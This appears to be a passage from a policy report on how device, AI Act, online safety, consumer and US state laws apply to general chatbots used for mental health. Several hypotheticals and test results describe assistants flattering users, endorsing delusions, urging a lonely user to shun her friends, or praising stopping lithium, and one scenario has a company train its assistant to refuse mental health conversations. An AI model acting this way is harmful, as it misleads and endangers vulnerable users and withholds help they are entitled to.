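Taking part in the AI in Mental Health Airlock, the sandbox that the MHRA and NICE launched in November, is also not authorisation. The Airlock extends a scheme that the MHRA began in 2024. It could still produce something useful for general assistants, such as agreed tests for how a chatbot responds to suicidal thoughts. But a company that says its assistant has no medical purpose has a good reason not to take part, because joining a medical device sandbox would undermine that claim.

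### Whether authorisation would do more harm than good

Opponents of device regulation argue that it would take away help that people already use. A company facing Class III requirements for its whole assistant might train it to refuse mental health conversations rather than pay to meet them. Some users who have told nobody else about their problems might then have no help at all. Slow approval could also keep worse models in use. GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o in the *DelusionEval* tests, but if OpenAI had needed a year to get approval for GPT-5.4, its users would have spent that year with an older model.

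Authorisation could have another drawback in the US. At the committee meeting, Abrams said he feared that companies would use it as a defence against claims by people they had harmed. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that full premarket approval blocks many state-law claims about a device's design or warnings. *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) had generally left such claims open for devices with 510(k) clearance. If ChatGPT went through full approval, a family with claims like the Raines' might find it harder to sue over a later death.

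Supporters of regulation reply that the present system rewards companies for avoiding medical claims. A company that runs a trial and claims to treat depression must meet all the requirements of device law, while a competitor can offer similar conversations as wellbeing support and face almost none. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" and that nobody wants to be the guinea pig. Lighter requirements for devices would narrow the difference but not remove it, because making no medical claim would still be cheaper.

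The argument about incentives has stronger evidence, since companies already behave as it describes. The argument about lost help is a prediction that depends on what regulators would demand. It is persuasive against requiring authorisation for every mental health conversation with a general assistant, but much weaker against requiring independent tests of a few dangerous situations before each major release. OpenAI already tests for some of these situations itself, and a refusal to talk would count as a failure under the FDA's proposed benchmarks. Such tests would not need to wait for a clinical trial. However, they would have to apply regardless of what the maker says its product is for, which current device law can't require.

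## What the EU AI Act requires of general assistants

The EU AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets some requirements for every general assistant, whatever its maker says it is for. It covers any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based (see the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It therefore applies to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

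The Act bans a few practices outright, sets detailed requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, and requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI. It also places separate duties on the makers of foundation models. The high-risk requirements are the closest to device regulation, but they probably won't apply to general assistants. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, delayed the high-risk requirements and changed who enforces the Act.

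### High-risk status

An AI system must meet two conditions to be high-risk under Article 6(1), as datalawgy explains in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. It must be a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law must require an outside body to assess the product. Annex I includes the Medical Device Regulation, so a therapy chatbot in Class IIa or above meets both conditions. A general assistant that is not a medical device meets neither, even if many people with depression use it, so the gap in device law carries over into the AI Act.

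The omnibus added that AI systems whose failure would endanger health and safety count as safety components, but they still have to belong to a product that Annex I covers. ChatGPT could certainly endanger someone by failing in a crisis, but it usually isn't part of such a product, so the addition usually doesn't cover it.

If ChatGPT were a Class III medical device, OpenAI would have to meet the AI Act's requirements on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. A notified body would check these together with the requirements of medical device law. Human oversight would be the hardest to provide, since nobody supervises a user's conversation with ChatGPT about, for example, panic attacks.

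High-risk status would also help small companies that build medical products on someone else's model. Under Article 25, the model's supplier must agree in writing to provide the information and technical access that the product's maker needs to comply, whereas the FDA's discussion paper suggests only a voluntary file. But a company that turns a finished assistant into a high-risk product may get less help, because the assistant's maker has no duty to cooperate if it has clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. OpenAI could do this with a sentence in its terms of use.

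### Uses listed in Annex III

The Act also treats the uses listed in Annex III as high-risk, whether or not the product is a medical device. The list does not include therapy, counselling or emotional support, but two of its entries cover closely related uses.

One high-risk category in the EU AI Act covers systems that sort emergency calls or triage emergency patients. The Act, like device law, classifies a system by the intended purpose the maker states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT for triage, although an assistant does something similar when it tells a suicidal user to call an ambulance immediately. A hospital that used ChatGPT for triage would change its intended purpose and take on the maker's duties.

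In May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines for consultation, which confirm that intended purpose "plays an important role" in classification, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. The draft also calls for makers to describe a product's purpose consistently in all their materials, according to Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*. As in device law, a disclaimer would not protect a company that advertised its assistant for emergency triage.

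The other entry covers emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. This definition excludes an assistant that infers depression from typed messages, but it could include a voice mode designed to detect distress in the user's tone. Oddly, a product that analyses tone of voice could therefore face stricter rules than one that reads a typed suicide plan.

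### The bans on manipulation and exploitation

Article 5 has banned harmful manipulation and the harmful exploitation of vulnerable people since February 2025. It applies to every AI system, so a company can't avoid it with a disclaimer. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban on manipulation covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". A regulator would have to show that the technique appreciably impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision and led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It would also have to show that this caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, which includes serious harm to mental health.

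Suppose a lonely woman wants to end a conversation and the assistant replies that her friends will never understand her as it does. If replies like this lead her to cut off her friends and she becomes seriously ill, the company may have broken the AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques. An assistant that misses the signs of mania and helps a man plan to spend his savings could do just as much damage, but the ban probably doesn't cover it because the reply is a clinical mistake rather than a manipulative technique.

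It is harder to say whether the ban on manipulative techniques covers flattery. Companies train models partly on which replies people prefer, and people tend to prefer agreement. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the bans accept that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training without anyone intending it. A regulator could argue that an assistant that keeps endorsing a user's delusions has learned such a technique. The company could answer that it has been trying to train the behaviour out, and the large improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 in the *DelusionEval* tests would support that claim.

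The ban on exploitation covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It applies even if the system uses no manipulative technique. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that pushes people with mental disabilities to buy expensive medical products.

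Teenagers are covered because of their age. For adults, the Act's preamble uses the definition of disability in EU accessibility law, which refers to long-term impairments, including mental ones. Someone who has lived with schizophrenia for years would probably qualify, but someone who became suicidal last week after a divorce might not, even if they were in more immediate danger.

Because harm only has to be reasonably likely, a regulator can act before anyone dies. It could use scripted tests like those by Liao and colleagues as evidence of how a chatbot treats vulnerable users. It would still have to show that the replies distort real people's behaviour, which such tests can't do.

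Good therapy also tries to change behaviour, for instance by persuading someone with a phobia to face what frightens them. The Act's preamble says the bans should not affect lawful psychological treatment that meets medical standards. A certified therapy app could rely on this more easily than ChatGPT, which OpenAI says does not provide treatment.

### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

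Under Article 50(1), the maker of a chatbot must design it so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), this duty falls on whichever company offers the chatbot under its own name, even if the chatbot is free and the company is outside the EU. Makers must also ensure that software can identify the text their systems generate as artificial.

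The duty to tell users that they are talking to an AI matters most for products that imitate people, such as Character.AI's "Therapist" character. It matters much less for ChatGPT, because nearly all its users know it is an AI. Knowing this doesn't tell a user whether the chatbot's advice about an antidepressant is safe. It also doesn't necessarily protect someone with delusions about AI, who may trust the chatbot more because it is a machine.

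### Foundation model duties and the Code of Practice

The makers of foundation models must document how they built the model, give information to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but none of these requirements covers how the model responds to someone in distress.

Makers of the most capable models have further duties because the Act treats these models as posing *systemic risk*. It presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, which the models behind the leading assistants almost certainly exceed. Makers must test these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Systemic risk includes foreseeable damage to public health that can spread at scale, so it could cover a model that worsened the mental health of millions of people.

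However, the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A company could argue that older and weaker models also mishandle delusions, often more than its newest ones do. That argument is convincing for simple mistakes, but less so for an assistant that remembers months of conversation and is unusually persuasive.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet these duties. It is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and "harmful manipulation".

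The Code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. It mentions persuasion over many turns of conversation, which resembles how people become attached to chatbots. But it mainly addresses influence on a political scale, such as an attempt to sway an election. An assistant that validates one user's suicidal thoughts does not fit this description, because it is not strategically targeting a population.

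The Code's signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, so a company could choose to assess mental health as one of them. The Code's rules on serious incidents cover serious harm to a person's mental health. But the Code contains no test of how a model responds to suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and no minimum score. It also doesn't require a company such as OpenAI to have a psychiatrist review its model's replies.

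### What applies in December 2026

The omnibus delayed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems because the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before those requirements were due to start. The delay does not affect the bans or the model duties, and most of the transparency duties began on time, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains.

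| Duty | Position on 5 December 2026 | Effect of the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and exploitation | In force since February 2025. | No change to these bans. |
| Foundation model duties | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027. | No change to the main duties. |
| Telling users they are talking to an AI | In force since 2 August 2026. | No change. |
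| Marking generated text | In force for new systems since 2 August 2026 and for older ones since 2 December. | Gave older systems four more months. |
| Requirements for uses in Annex III | Not yet in force. | Delayed from August 2026 to December 2027. |
| Requirements for high-risk medical devices | Not yet in force. | Delayed from August 2027 to August 2028. |

The delay makes little immediate difference to an assistant that is neither a device nor sold for a use listed in Annex III, because the delayed requirements would not have applied to it. The delay benefits companies that make regulated products, including therapy chatbots.

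### The proposed revision of device law

The EU may soon loosen the link between the AI Act and device law. Medical devices are in Section A of the Act's Annex I, so high-risk devices have to meet the Act's requirements directly. Almost none of the Act applies to products in Section B, and the EU is meant to write equivalent requirements into the law for each kind of product instead.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B as part of a wider revision of the Medical Device Regulation, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). The Commission would then update the device regulation's requirements, taking the AI Act into account, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*.

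The European Parliament voted by a large majority in March 2026 to make the same move through the omnibus, Medical Device Network reported. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to keep both laws in parallel and prevailed, according to MedTech Europe, the device industry's trade body. The omnibus moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A, so the proposal now depends on the revision of device law. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported on 25 November that Parliament would vote on the revision in December. Parliament would still have to agree a text with the Council.

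*Medical AI at Risk* (2026), by the campaign group Health Action International, objected to the move when Parliament was considering it for the omnibus, arguing that devices would keep the high-risk label without meaningful high-risk duties. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues that device law already requires clinical evidence and monitoring after sale, so a second procedure would duplicate work without making patients safer. The industry is probably right about duplication for a glucose monitor. For a therapy chatbot, much depends on whether the Commission's new requirements address problems such as a model behaving differently in long conversations.

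If Article 2(2) of the AI Act is read literally, the move would also free a certified therapy chatbot from the bans in Article 5 and the transparency duties in Article 50, while ChatGPT remained subject to both. Article 2(2) lists the only provisions that apply to high-risk systems in Section B, and these two articles are not among them. Legislators probably don't intend this exemption and could correct it in the final text.

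None of this would bring general assistants under device law. The revision could reduce the number of high-risk products. If a looser Rule 11 put some software into Class I, it would no longer need assessment by a notified body and so would no longer meet the conditions in Article 6(1).

### Who enforces the Act

The AI Office alone now enforces the Act against an assistant if the same company, or group of companies, makes both the assistant and its model, as with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Before the omnibus, the AI Office was responsible mainly for foundation models, and national authorities were due to supervise most products built on them. National authorities still supervise a wellness app that a small company builds on OpenAI's API.

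The AI Office also supervises AI systems that form part of a very large online search engine. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as one under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*.

Notified bodies assess medical devices before sale, and national authorities monitor them afterwards. If Claude became a medical device, supervision under the AI Act would pass from the AI Office to a national authority, because the European Union's omnibus regulation excludes products covered by Annex I from the AI Office's supervision. The rule for large search engines has no such exception, so the AI Office could arguably keep supervising ChatGPT even if it were a device. A national device regulator would then enforce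 device law against OpenAI while the AI Office enforced the AI Act.

### Where a complaint would go

Suppose a man in Lyon with bipolar disorder tells ChatGPT that he wants to stop taking lithium, and it praises his decision. He stops and is hospitalized, and his sister wants someone to investigate.

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act can complain to the authority that supervises the product, which for ChatGPT is the AI Office. The complainant would have to point to a breach, most likely manipulation or exploitation under Article 5. Showing that a chatbot's advice was dangerous would not be enough. The AI Office can investigate after a complaint but doesn't have to.

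She could instead go to the French authority responsible for the AI Act. If that authority had good reason to suspect a breach, it could send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office would have to say within four months whether it would act. This seems better than complaining to the AI Office herself, because the law sets no deadline for answering her complaint.

She could also write to the ANSM, the French medical device regulator, which would first have to decide whether ChatGPT is a device. No notified body could help, because OpenAI has never asked one to assess ChatGPT. She could not use the Act's formal procedure for complaints about the underlying model, because it is open only to companies that build products on that model. Her brother would have to seek compensation separately. None of these authorities would have to ask a psychiatrist whether the reply was safe.

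### Whether enforcement would be enough

One can reasonably argue that the EU already has the law it needs and should use it before writing more rules. The AI Act's bans apply to every assistant and carry very large fines, and model makers must deal with foreseeable risks to public health. The AI Office can demand documents and access to a company's systems, inspect its premises and appoint independent experts, who could include psychiatrists. On this view, using these powers would also give companies more reason to fix dangerous behaviour now than the prospect of a new law that might take years to pass.

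The argument depends on enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Commission faces criticism over the pace and resourcing of its work on the Act. The omnibus requires the AI Office to have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure.

None of the duties that apply to general assistants sets a clinical standard, and better funding would not change that. A company can tell users that its assistant is an AI, avoid manipulating them and document its model thoroughly, while the assistant still responds to a user's mania as if it were confidence. An expert appointed by the AI Office might find the reply dangerous. The expert's job, though, would be to help establish whether the company had broken the Act, and giving poor psychiatric advice does not in itself break it.

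The argument has more force for the worst conduct. If a company deliberately designed an assistant to make lonely teenagers dependent on it, the AI Office would not need a clinical standard to act. But most of the failures that researchers have measured are everyday failures of care, such as missed warning signs, and for these the reply is stronger.

The EU can regulate a general system without relying on its intended purpose, as it did in the omnibus. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this, and any system without reasonable safeguards whose design makes such images a foreseeable and reproducible result. Legislators could write a similar rule for replies that encourage suicide. Such a rule would be harder to apply to less obvious failures, such as a poor reply to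 a person who may be becoming manic, because someone would first have to define the right reply, and clinicians often disagree about it.

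## How online safety, consumer and state laws reach chatbots

Besides device law and the AI Act, online safety law covers harmful content that a chatbot gives its users, and consumer law covers misleading claims that its maker makes about it. Since 2025, several US states have also written rules for chatbots that offer therapy or companionship. Regulators can enforce all of these laws without first deciding that a chatbot is a medical device, but each law has its own conditions for when it applies, and general assistants don't always meet them.

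### The UK Online Safety Act

The *Online Safety Act 2023* mainly covers search engines and services where one user can see what another has posted. It also covers services that publish pornography. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a chatbot falls outside the Act if its users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornographic content. A counselling chatbot that answers only from its own model would therefore fall outside the Act, even if it responded badly to a suicidal user.

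ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all search the web, so the Act probably covers them at least in part. A feature that lets users share content with each other can also bring a service under the Act, even if nobody uses it. It is less clear whether the Act's duties apply to a reply that an assistant writes without searching. If someone describes a panic attack, the first answer may come from the model alone and the second from a web search. In March 2026, two ministers acknowledged that the Act has "an uneven application" to generative AI and leaves some chatbots unregulated (Hanson and Levitt, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*).

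A company covered by the Act must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, take proportionate measures to reduce it, and repeat the assessment before any significant change to the service. If children are likely to use the service, the company must also protect them from some legal content, such as material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and can ask a court to block the service. *The Online Safety Act*, a briefing for MPs (Woodhouse, 2026), notes that Ofcom has already fined platforms over illegal content and pornography but cannot resolve individual complaints.

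For adults, these duties cover only illegal content, which leaves out most bad advice. Telling a man with bipolar disorder that he no longer needs lithium is dangerous but not usually a crime. Encouraging suicide is a crime only if someone intends to encourage it. When a bot produces the content, the relevant state of mind under section 192 of the Act is that of the person presumed to control the bot. It would be very hard to show that anyone at OpenAI intended a user to die, so even a reply that encouraged suicide might not count as illegal content.

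### The power to extend the Act

Parliament partly addressed the gap in April 2026. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act, with Parliament's approval, to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI to commit the serious crimes that that Act lists as priority offences. The power covers any internet service that can generate content with AI, including a chatbot that has no search function and only one user at a time. Ministers could give the chatbot's maker the same duties on illegal content as social media companies, and let Ofcom demand information from it and fine it.

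Section 248 places no duty on chatbot makers until ministers make regulations. Ministers must report their progress to Parliament by 31 December 2026 unless they have already published draft regulations.

The main limit on ministers' power to amend the Online Safety Act is that it covers only illegal content and priority offences. Ministers could probably fix the problem of intent, because they may amend any provision of the Act that mentions a bot. But they may not change the Act's definition of harm, and they could not use this power to set a standard for how chatbots respond to mania or depression.

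On 18 March 2026, the House of Lords passed amendments that would have made it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act. The new AI offences listed in Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) concern tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

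A second power protects children from a wider range of harms. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, in its part on *Online safety etc*, lets ministers require companies to keep children below a chosen age off particular internet services or features, or to limit how long they spend there. The power requires only a risk of harm to children, so it can apply even when the content is legal. For example, ministers could ban under-16s from a chatbot's companion mode or limit them to an hour a day. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* predicts that the government will use its powers under both 2026 Acts.

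Restricting access doesn't improve the replies the remaining users get. It could also take away the only place some teenagers talk about their problems, since most of the young people in RAND's survey who had asked a chatbot for advice had told nobody.

### UK product and consumer law

Product safety law applies to physical things, which limits its use for regulating chatbots. The *Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025* lets ministers set requirements for products and their components, including software, but it defines a product as a tangible item, as Jones Day's *Product Regulation and Metrology Bill Receives Royal Assent* (2025) explains. So ministers could regulate a chatbot inside a talking teddy bear, but probably not ChatGPT in a web browser, even if both would give a child the same reply.

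The law's approach to risk would suit general assistants much better. Under the UK Parliament's *Product Regulation and Metrology Bill*, as the Lords amended it, a product presents a risk if it could endanger someone's health, including their mental health, when used as intended or "under conditions which can reasonably be foreseen". OpenAI publishes estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, so it could hardly claim that it can't foresee people using its chatbot in a crisis. If Parliament extended the definition of a product to standalone software, a disclaimer about intended use would protect the company much less than it does under device law.

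Product regulation wouldn't necessarily require a licence. A licence is permission from a public authority, which examines a product before sale and can refuse permission. Many ordinary products need only a *declaration of conformity*, in which the maker states that the product meets the legal requirements. A toy company, for example, tests its toy, keeps the results on file, signs the declaration and starts selling. The authorities may never look at the file unless they do a spot check or something goes wrong. The 2025 Act also lets ministers require certification by an outside body, or presume that a product complies if it meets a chosen technical standard.

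A declaration for a general assistant would cost little and would not delay new models. It would also make the company legally responsible for a specific statement, such as how often its assistant responds safely to a suicidal user. But the company would be assessing its own assistant, and the declaration would tell the public little until someone had defined a safe response. Under a licence, a regulator would check each new model before release, but it would need enough staff to do so, and users would have to wait.

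UK consumer law covers software. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans misleading commercial practices, and since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court first. Falsely claiming that a product can cure an illness is always unlawful. If a company advertised its assistant as a substitute for a therapist without evidence, the authority could act whether or not the MHRA considered the assistant a medical device. The Act offers much less protection when a company advertises its assistant accurately but the assistant gives dangerous replies.

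Two parliamentary committees have criticised this mixture of laws. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls it "patchy and confused" and says that AI developers can too easily pass liability to the companies that use their systems. The liability point matters more for a wellness app built on another company's model than for ChatGPT, which OpenAI both develops and sells.

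The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) identified ten gaps in UK law on advanced AI, including the lack of safety evidence before release. It recommends a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and measures to close each gap. The UK AI Security Institute tests models, but the committee points out that companies cooperate voluntarily and don't have to give it access before release. The committee's recommendations don't bind the government, and the report is about risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, not mental health. Even if the law required safety evidence before release, the tests used to produce it could leave out depression and psychosis.

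### US state laws

American states have gone further than the UK in writing rules specifically for chatbots. Some restrict who may offer AI therapy or how companies may market it, some require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and others require companies to have a plan for dealing with suicidal users.

Illinois has one of the strictest bans on AI therapy. Since August 2025, nobody there may offer or advertise therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work but may not let it conduct therapy with their clients. The law defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health, but exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. The maker of a general assistant can argue that its product doesn't offer therapy, even if a user receives something very similar.

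The ban led Slingshot AI to stop offering Ash, its wellness chatbot, in Illinois, while ChatGPT remained available there. Former Ash users can have much the same conversations with a general assistant that was not designed for that purpose. As in device law, the company that is open about what its product is for faces stricter rules.

Nevada's 2025 law focuses on what companies say, and bars them from claiming that an AI system can provide professional mental health care or calling it a therapist. They also may not supply a system specifically programmed to do work that would count as such care if a person did it. The words "specifically programmed" probably exclude most general assistants from this ban.

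Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, restricts advertising in them and bans companies from selling users' health information. A chatbot is covered if its supplier says that it can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can. The reasonable-person test goes further than the UK and EU definitions of a medical device because a disclaimer alone doesn't exempt a chatbot. A state lawyer could use the chatbot's own replies to show what a reasonable person would believe. However, the law applies only if the conversations also resemble confidential talks with a therapist, which is true of only some conversations with ChatGPT.

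New York and California regulate *companion chatbots*. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's, SB 243, in January 2026. Both require companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. New York also requires regular reminders that the companion is not human. In California, a company that knows a user is under 18 must remind them at least every three hours to take a break.

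It is unclear whether these two laws cover general assistants. California's covers chatbots that give human-like replies and are *capable* of meeting a user's social needs over repeated conversations, which describes ChatGPT fairly well. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, but ChatGPT has many other uses. New York's definition is narrower because the company must have designed the system to simulate a sustained relationship, for example by remembering the user and asking unprompted questions about their feelings. A company could argue that it designed its assistant's memory to save users from repeating themselves.

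| State law | Enforcer and maximum penalty | Does it cover general assistants? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, ban on AI therapy | State licensing department; $10,000 per violation | Probably not, unless the maker offers therapy |
| Nevada, limits on marketing and supply | State health officials; $15,000 per violation | Only if the maker presents or programs the assistant as a provider of care |
| Utah, disclosure | Consumer protection division; administrative fines of $2,500 per violation | Arguable, because a reasonable user's belief counts |
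| New York, crisis protocol | Attorney general; $15,000 a day | Arguable |
| California, crisis protocol | Injured users can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, if higher | Probably |

California is the only one of the five that clearly lets users sue to enforce the law. This could matter a great deal for a product with millions of users, though each claimant must show an injury. A second California law, AB 489, bans AI systems from using titles or phrases that falsely imply a healthcare licence. It applies to a chatbot's replies as well as its advertising, so it covers a general assistant that tells someone it is a psychologist, but not one that gives bad advice without implying that it is licensed.

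In 2026, Tennessee banned companies from presenting an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. Washington and Oregon passed companion chatbot laws the same year that require crisis protocols from January 2027. Whether either law covers general assistants will depend on how courts read its definition of a companion. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 applies to any AI system, including a general assistant, but bans only those that a company develops or deploys intending to encourage self-harm or other specified harms. Like UK criminal law, it does not cover companies that did not intend their models to encourage such harm.

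The best-known enforcement cases rely on older laws and concern companion apps. Kentucky sued Character.AI under its consumer protection law in January 2026, alleging that the company had endangered children. In May, Pennsylvania sued the company under the state's medical licensing law, alleging that one of its characters had claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. These cases suggest that states don't always need a new law to act against false credentials. It would be harder to bring such a case over a general assistant that never claims to be a doctor.

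### The FTC and the federal challenge to state laws

The FTC can act against any company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It expects companies to have sound scientific evidence for health claims. It took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its AI performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims. The FTC could act on similar grounds against a company that advertised an untested chatbot as a therapist.

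The FTC can also act against companies that break their privacy promises. In 2023 the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC accused it of sharing users' health information with advertisers despite promising to keep it private. The FTC could use the same power if an assistant's maker broke a promise about medical records that users had connected to the assistant.

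The FTC has much less power over a chatbot's poor reply if the company makes no misleading claims. It can also ban *unfair* practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. To use this power against a general assistant, the FTC would have to weigh the harm to some users against the help to others, and no study has measured either well. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court ended its main route to recovering consumers' money directly through the courts.

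In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm to children and teenagers, how they make money from engagement, and what they tell parents. The inquiry covers makers of general assistants because people also use them for companionship. The companies must answer, but the orders are not accusations of lawbreaking. Because the inquiry focuses on young people, it leaves out most adults with mental health problems.

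The federal government has meanwhile tried to limit state regulation. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was directed to identify burdensome state AI laws, and states that have them could lose some federal broadband funding. The order also called for a proposal to Congress for a national law that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety.

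An executive order can't cancel a state law; that takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, and the White House sent Congress its recommendations in March. In April the department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law that concerns algorithmic discrimination rather than companion chatbots. States including Washington, Oregon and Tennessee kept passing chatbot laws after the order.

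Crisis protocols for children are probably the safest from this campaign. Protocols for adults are more exposed because the exception for child safety doesn't clearly cover them. California's law protects users of every age, so a national law with that exception might preserve only part of it.

### Platform and liability law in the EU

ChatGPT's designation as a very large search engine gives OpenAI further duties under the Digital Services Act. From about the end of the year, OpenAI must assess the serious risks the service poses to users' mental wellbeing, reduce them and pay for an independent audit every year. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. These duties are closer to a duty of care than anything in the AI Act, but OpenAI could argue that the designation does not cover conversations about depression that involve no search. Assistants without a designation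 have none of these duties.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for damage caused by defective products, and it explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and in technically complex cases it may presume that the product was defective or caused the harm.

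When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it, not only what the maker intended. This helps people harmed by a general assistant. But the directive's preamble says that information is not a product, and a company could argue that its assistant only supplies information. In *Krone* (2021), under the previous directive, the Court of Justice held that printing dangerous health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. An assistant is different because the company's software composes the advice for one person, but no court has yet ruled on this under the new directive.

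UK product liability law still covers "goods", which makes claims about standalone software uncertain, and the Law Commission is reviewing it. In the US, the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* allowed product liability claims over the app's design to proceed, but the parties settled before trial. In all these systems, a claim comes only after someone has been harmed, though the prospect of paying damages may persuade a company to fix a known problem sooner.

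### What crisis protocols miss

Chatbot laws can regulate a general assistant in ways that device law can't when its maker denies any medical purpose. California can require a suicide protocol without having to decide whether ChatGPT treats depression, Utah can consider what users reasonably believe, and an EU court can consider foreseeable use. A state can also introduce such a rule in months, without waiting for a clinical trial or making millions of people stop using a product.

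Critics can fairly object that crisis protocols deal only with the most visible harm. Software can detect a message such as "I want to kill myself". But someone who is becoming manic may sound cheerful and ask for help with a business plan, and someone with a delusion may ask for evidence that a neighbour is spying on them. An assistant could encourage both without triggering its suicide protocol. Emotional dependence is harder still to detect, because it may develop over months of conversations that each look harmless.

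Even for suicide, detecting the risk and giving a crisis number may not be enough. In tests by Liao and colleagues, Grok usually recognised the risk but still behaved harmfully. A company could satisfy a basic protocol by showing a helpline number while its assistant keeps agreeing with a user that their family would be better off without them. A company worried about penalties might also show the number whenever a user mentions sadness, which could discourage people from mentioning sadness at all.

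Legislators have good reasons to start with suicide prevention. The harm is irreversible, and nearly everyone agrees that an assistant should not give someone a method. People agree much less on how it should answer someone who might be manic. But a crisis protocol alone doesn't justify treating a company as safe for mental health. California's law goes somewhat beyond referral by also requiring a protocol for preventing suicidal content. To find out whether that protocol works, the state would have to test both whether the assistant gives a crisis number and what it says afterward.

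## How harm is detected and reported after release

Whether a regulator hears about a chatbot conversation that may have contributed to harm depends largely on whether the chatbot is a registered medical device. For example, a man in Leeds might tell a chatbot that he can't go on, and it might suggest a breathing exercise without asking whether he is thinking of suicide. Even if he takes an overdose a few hours later and spends four days in hospital, a regulator may never hear about the conversation if the chatbot isn't registered.

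### If the chatbot is a registered device

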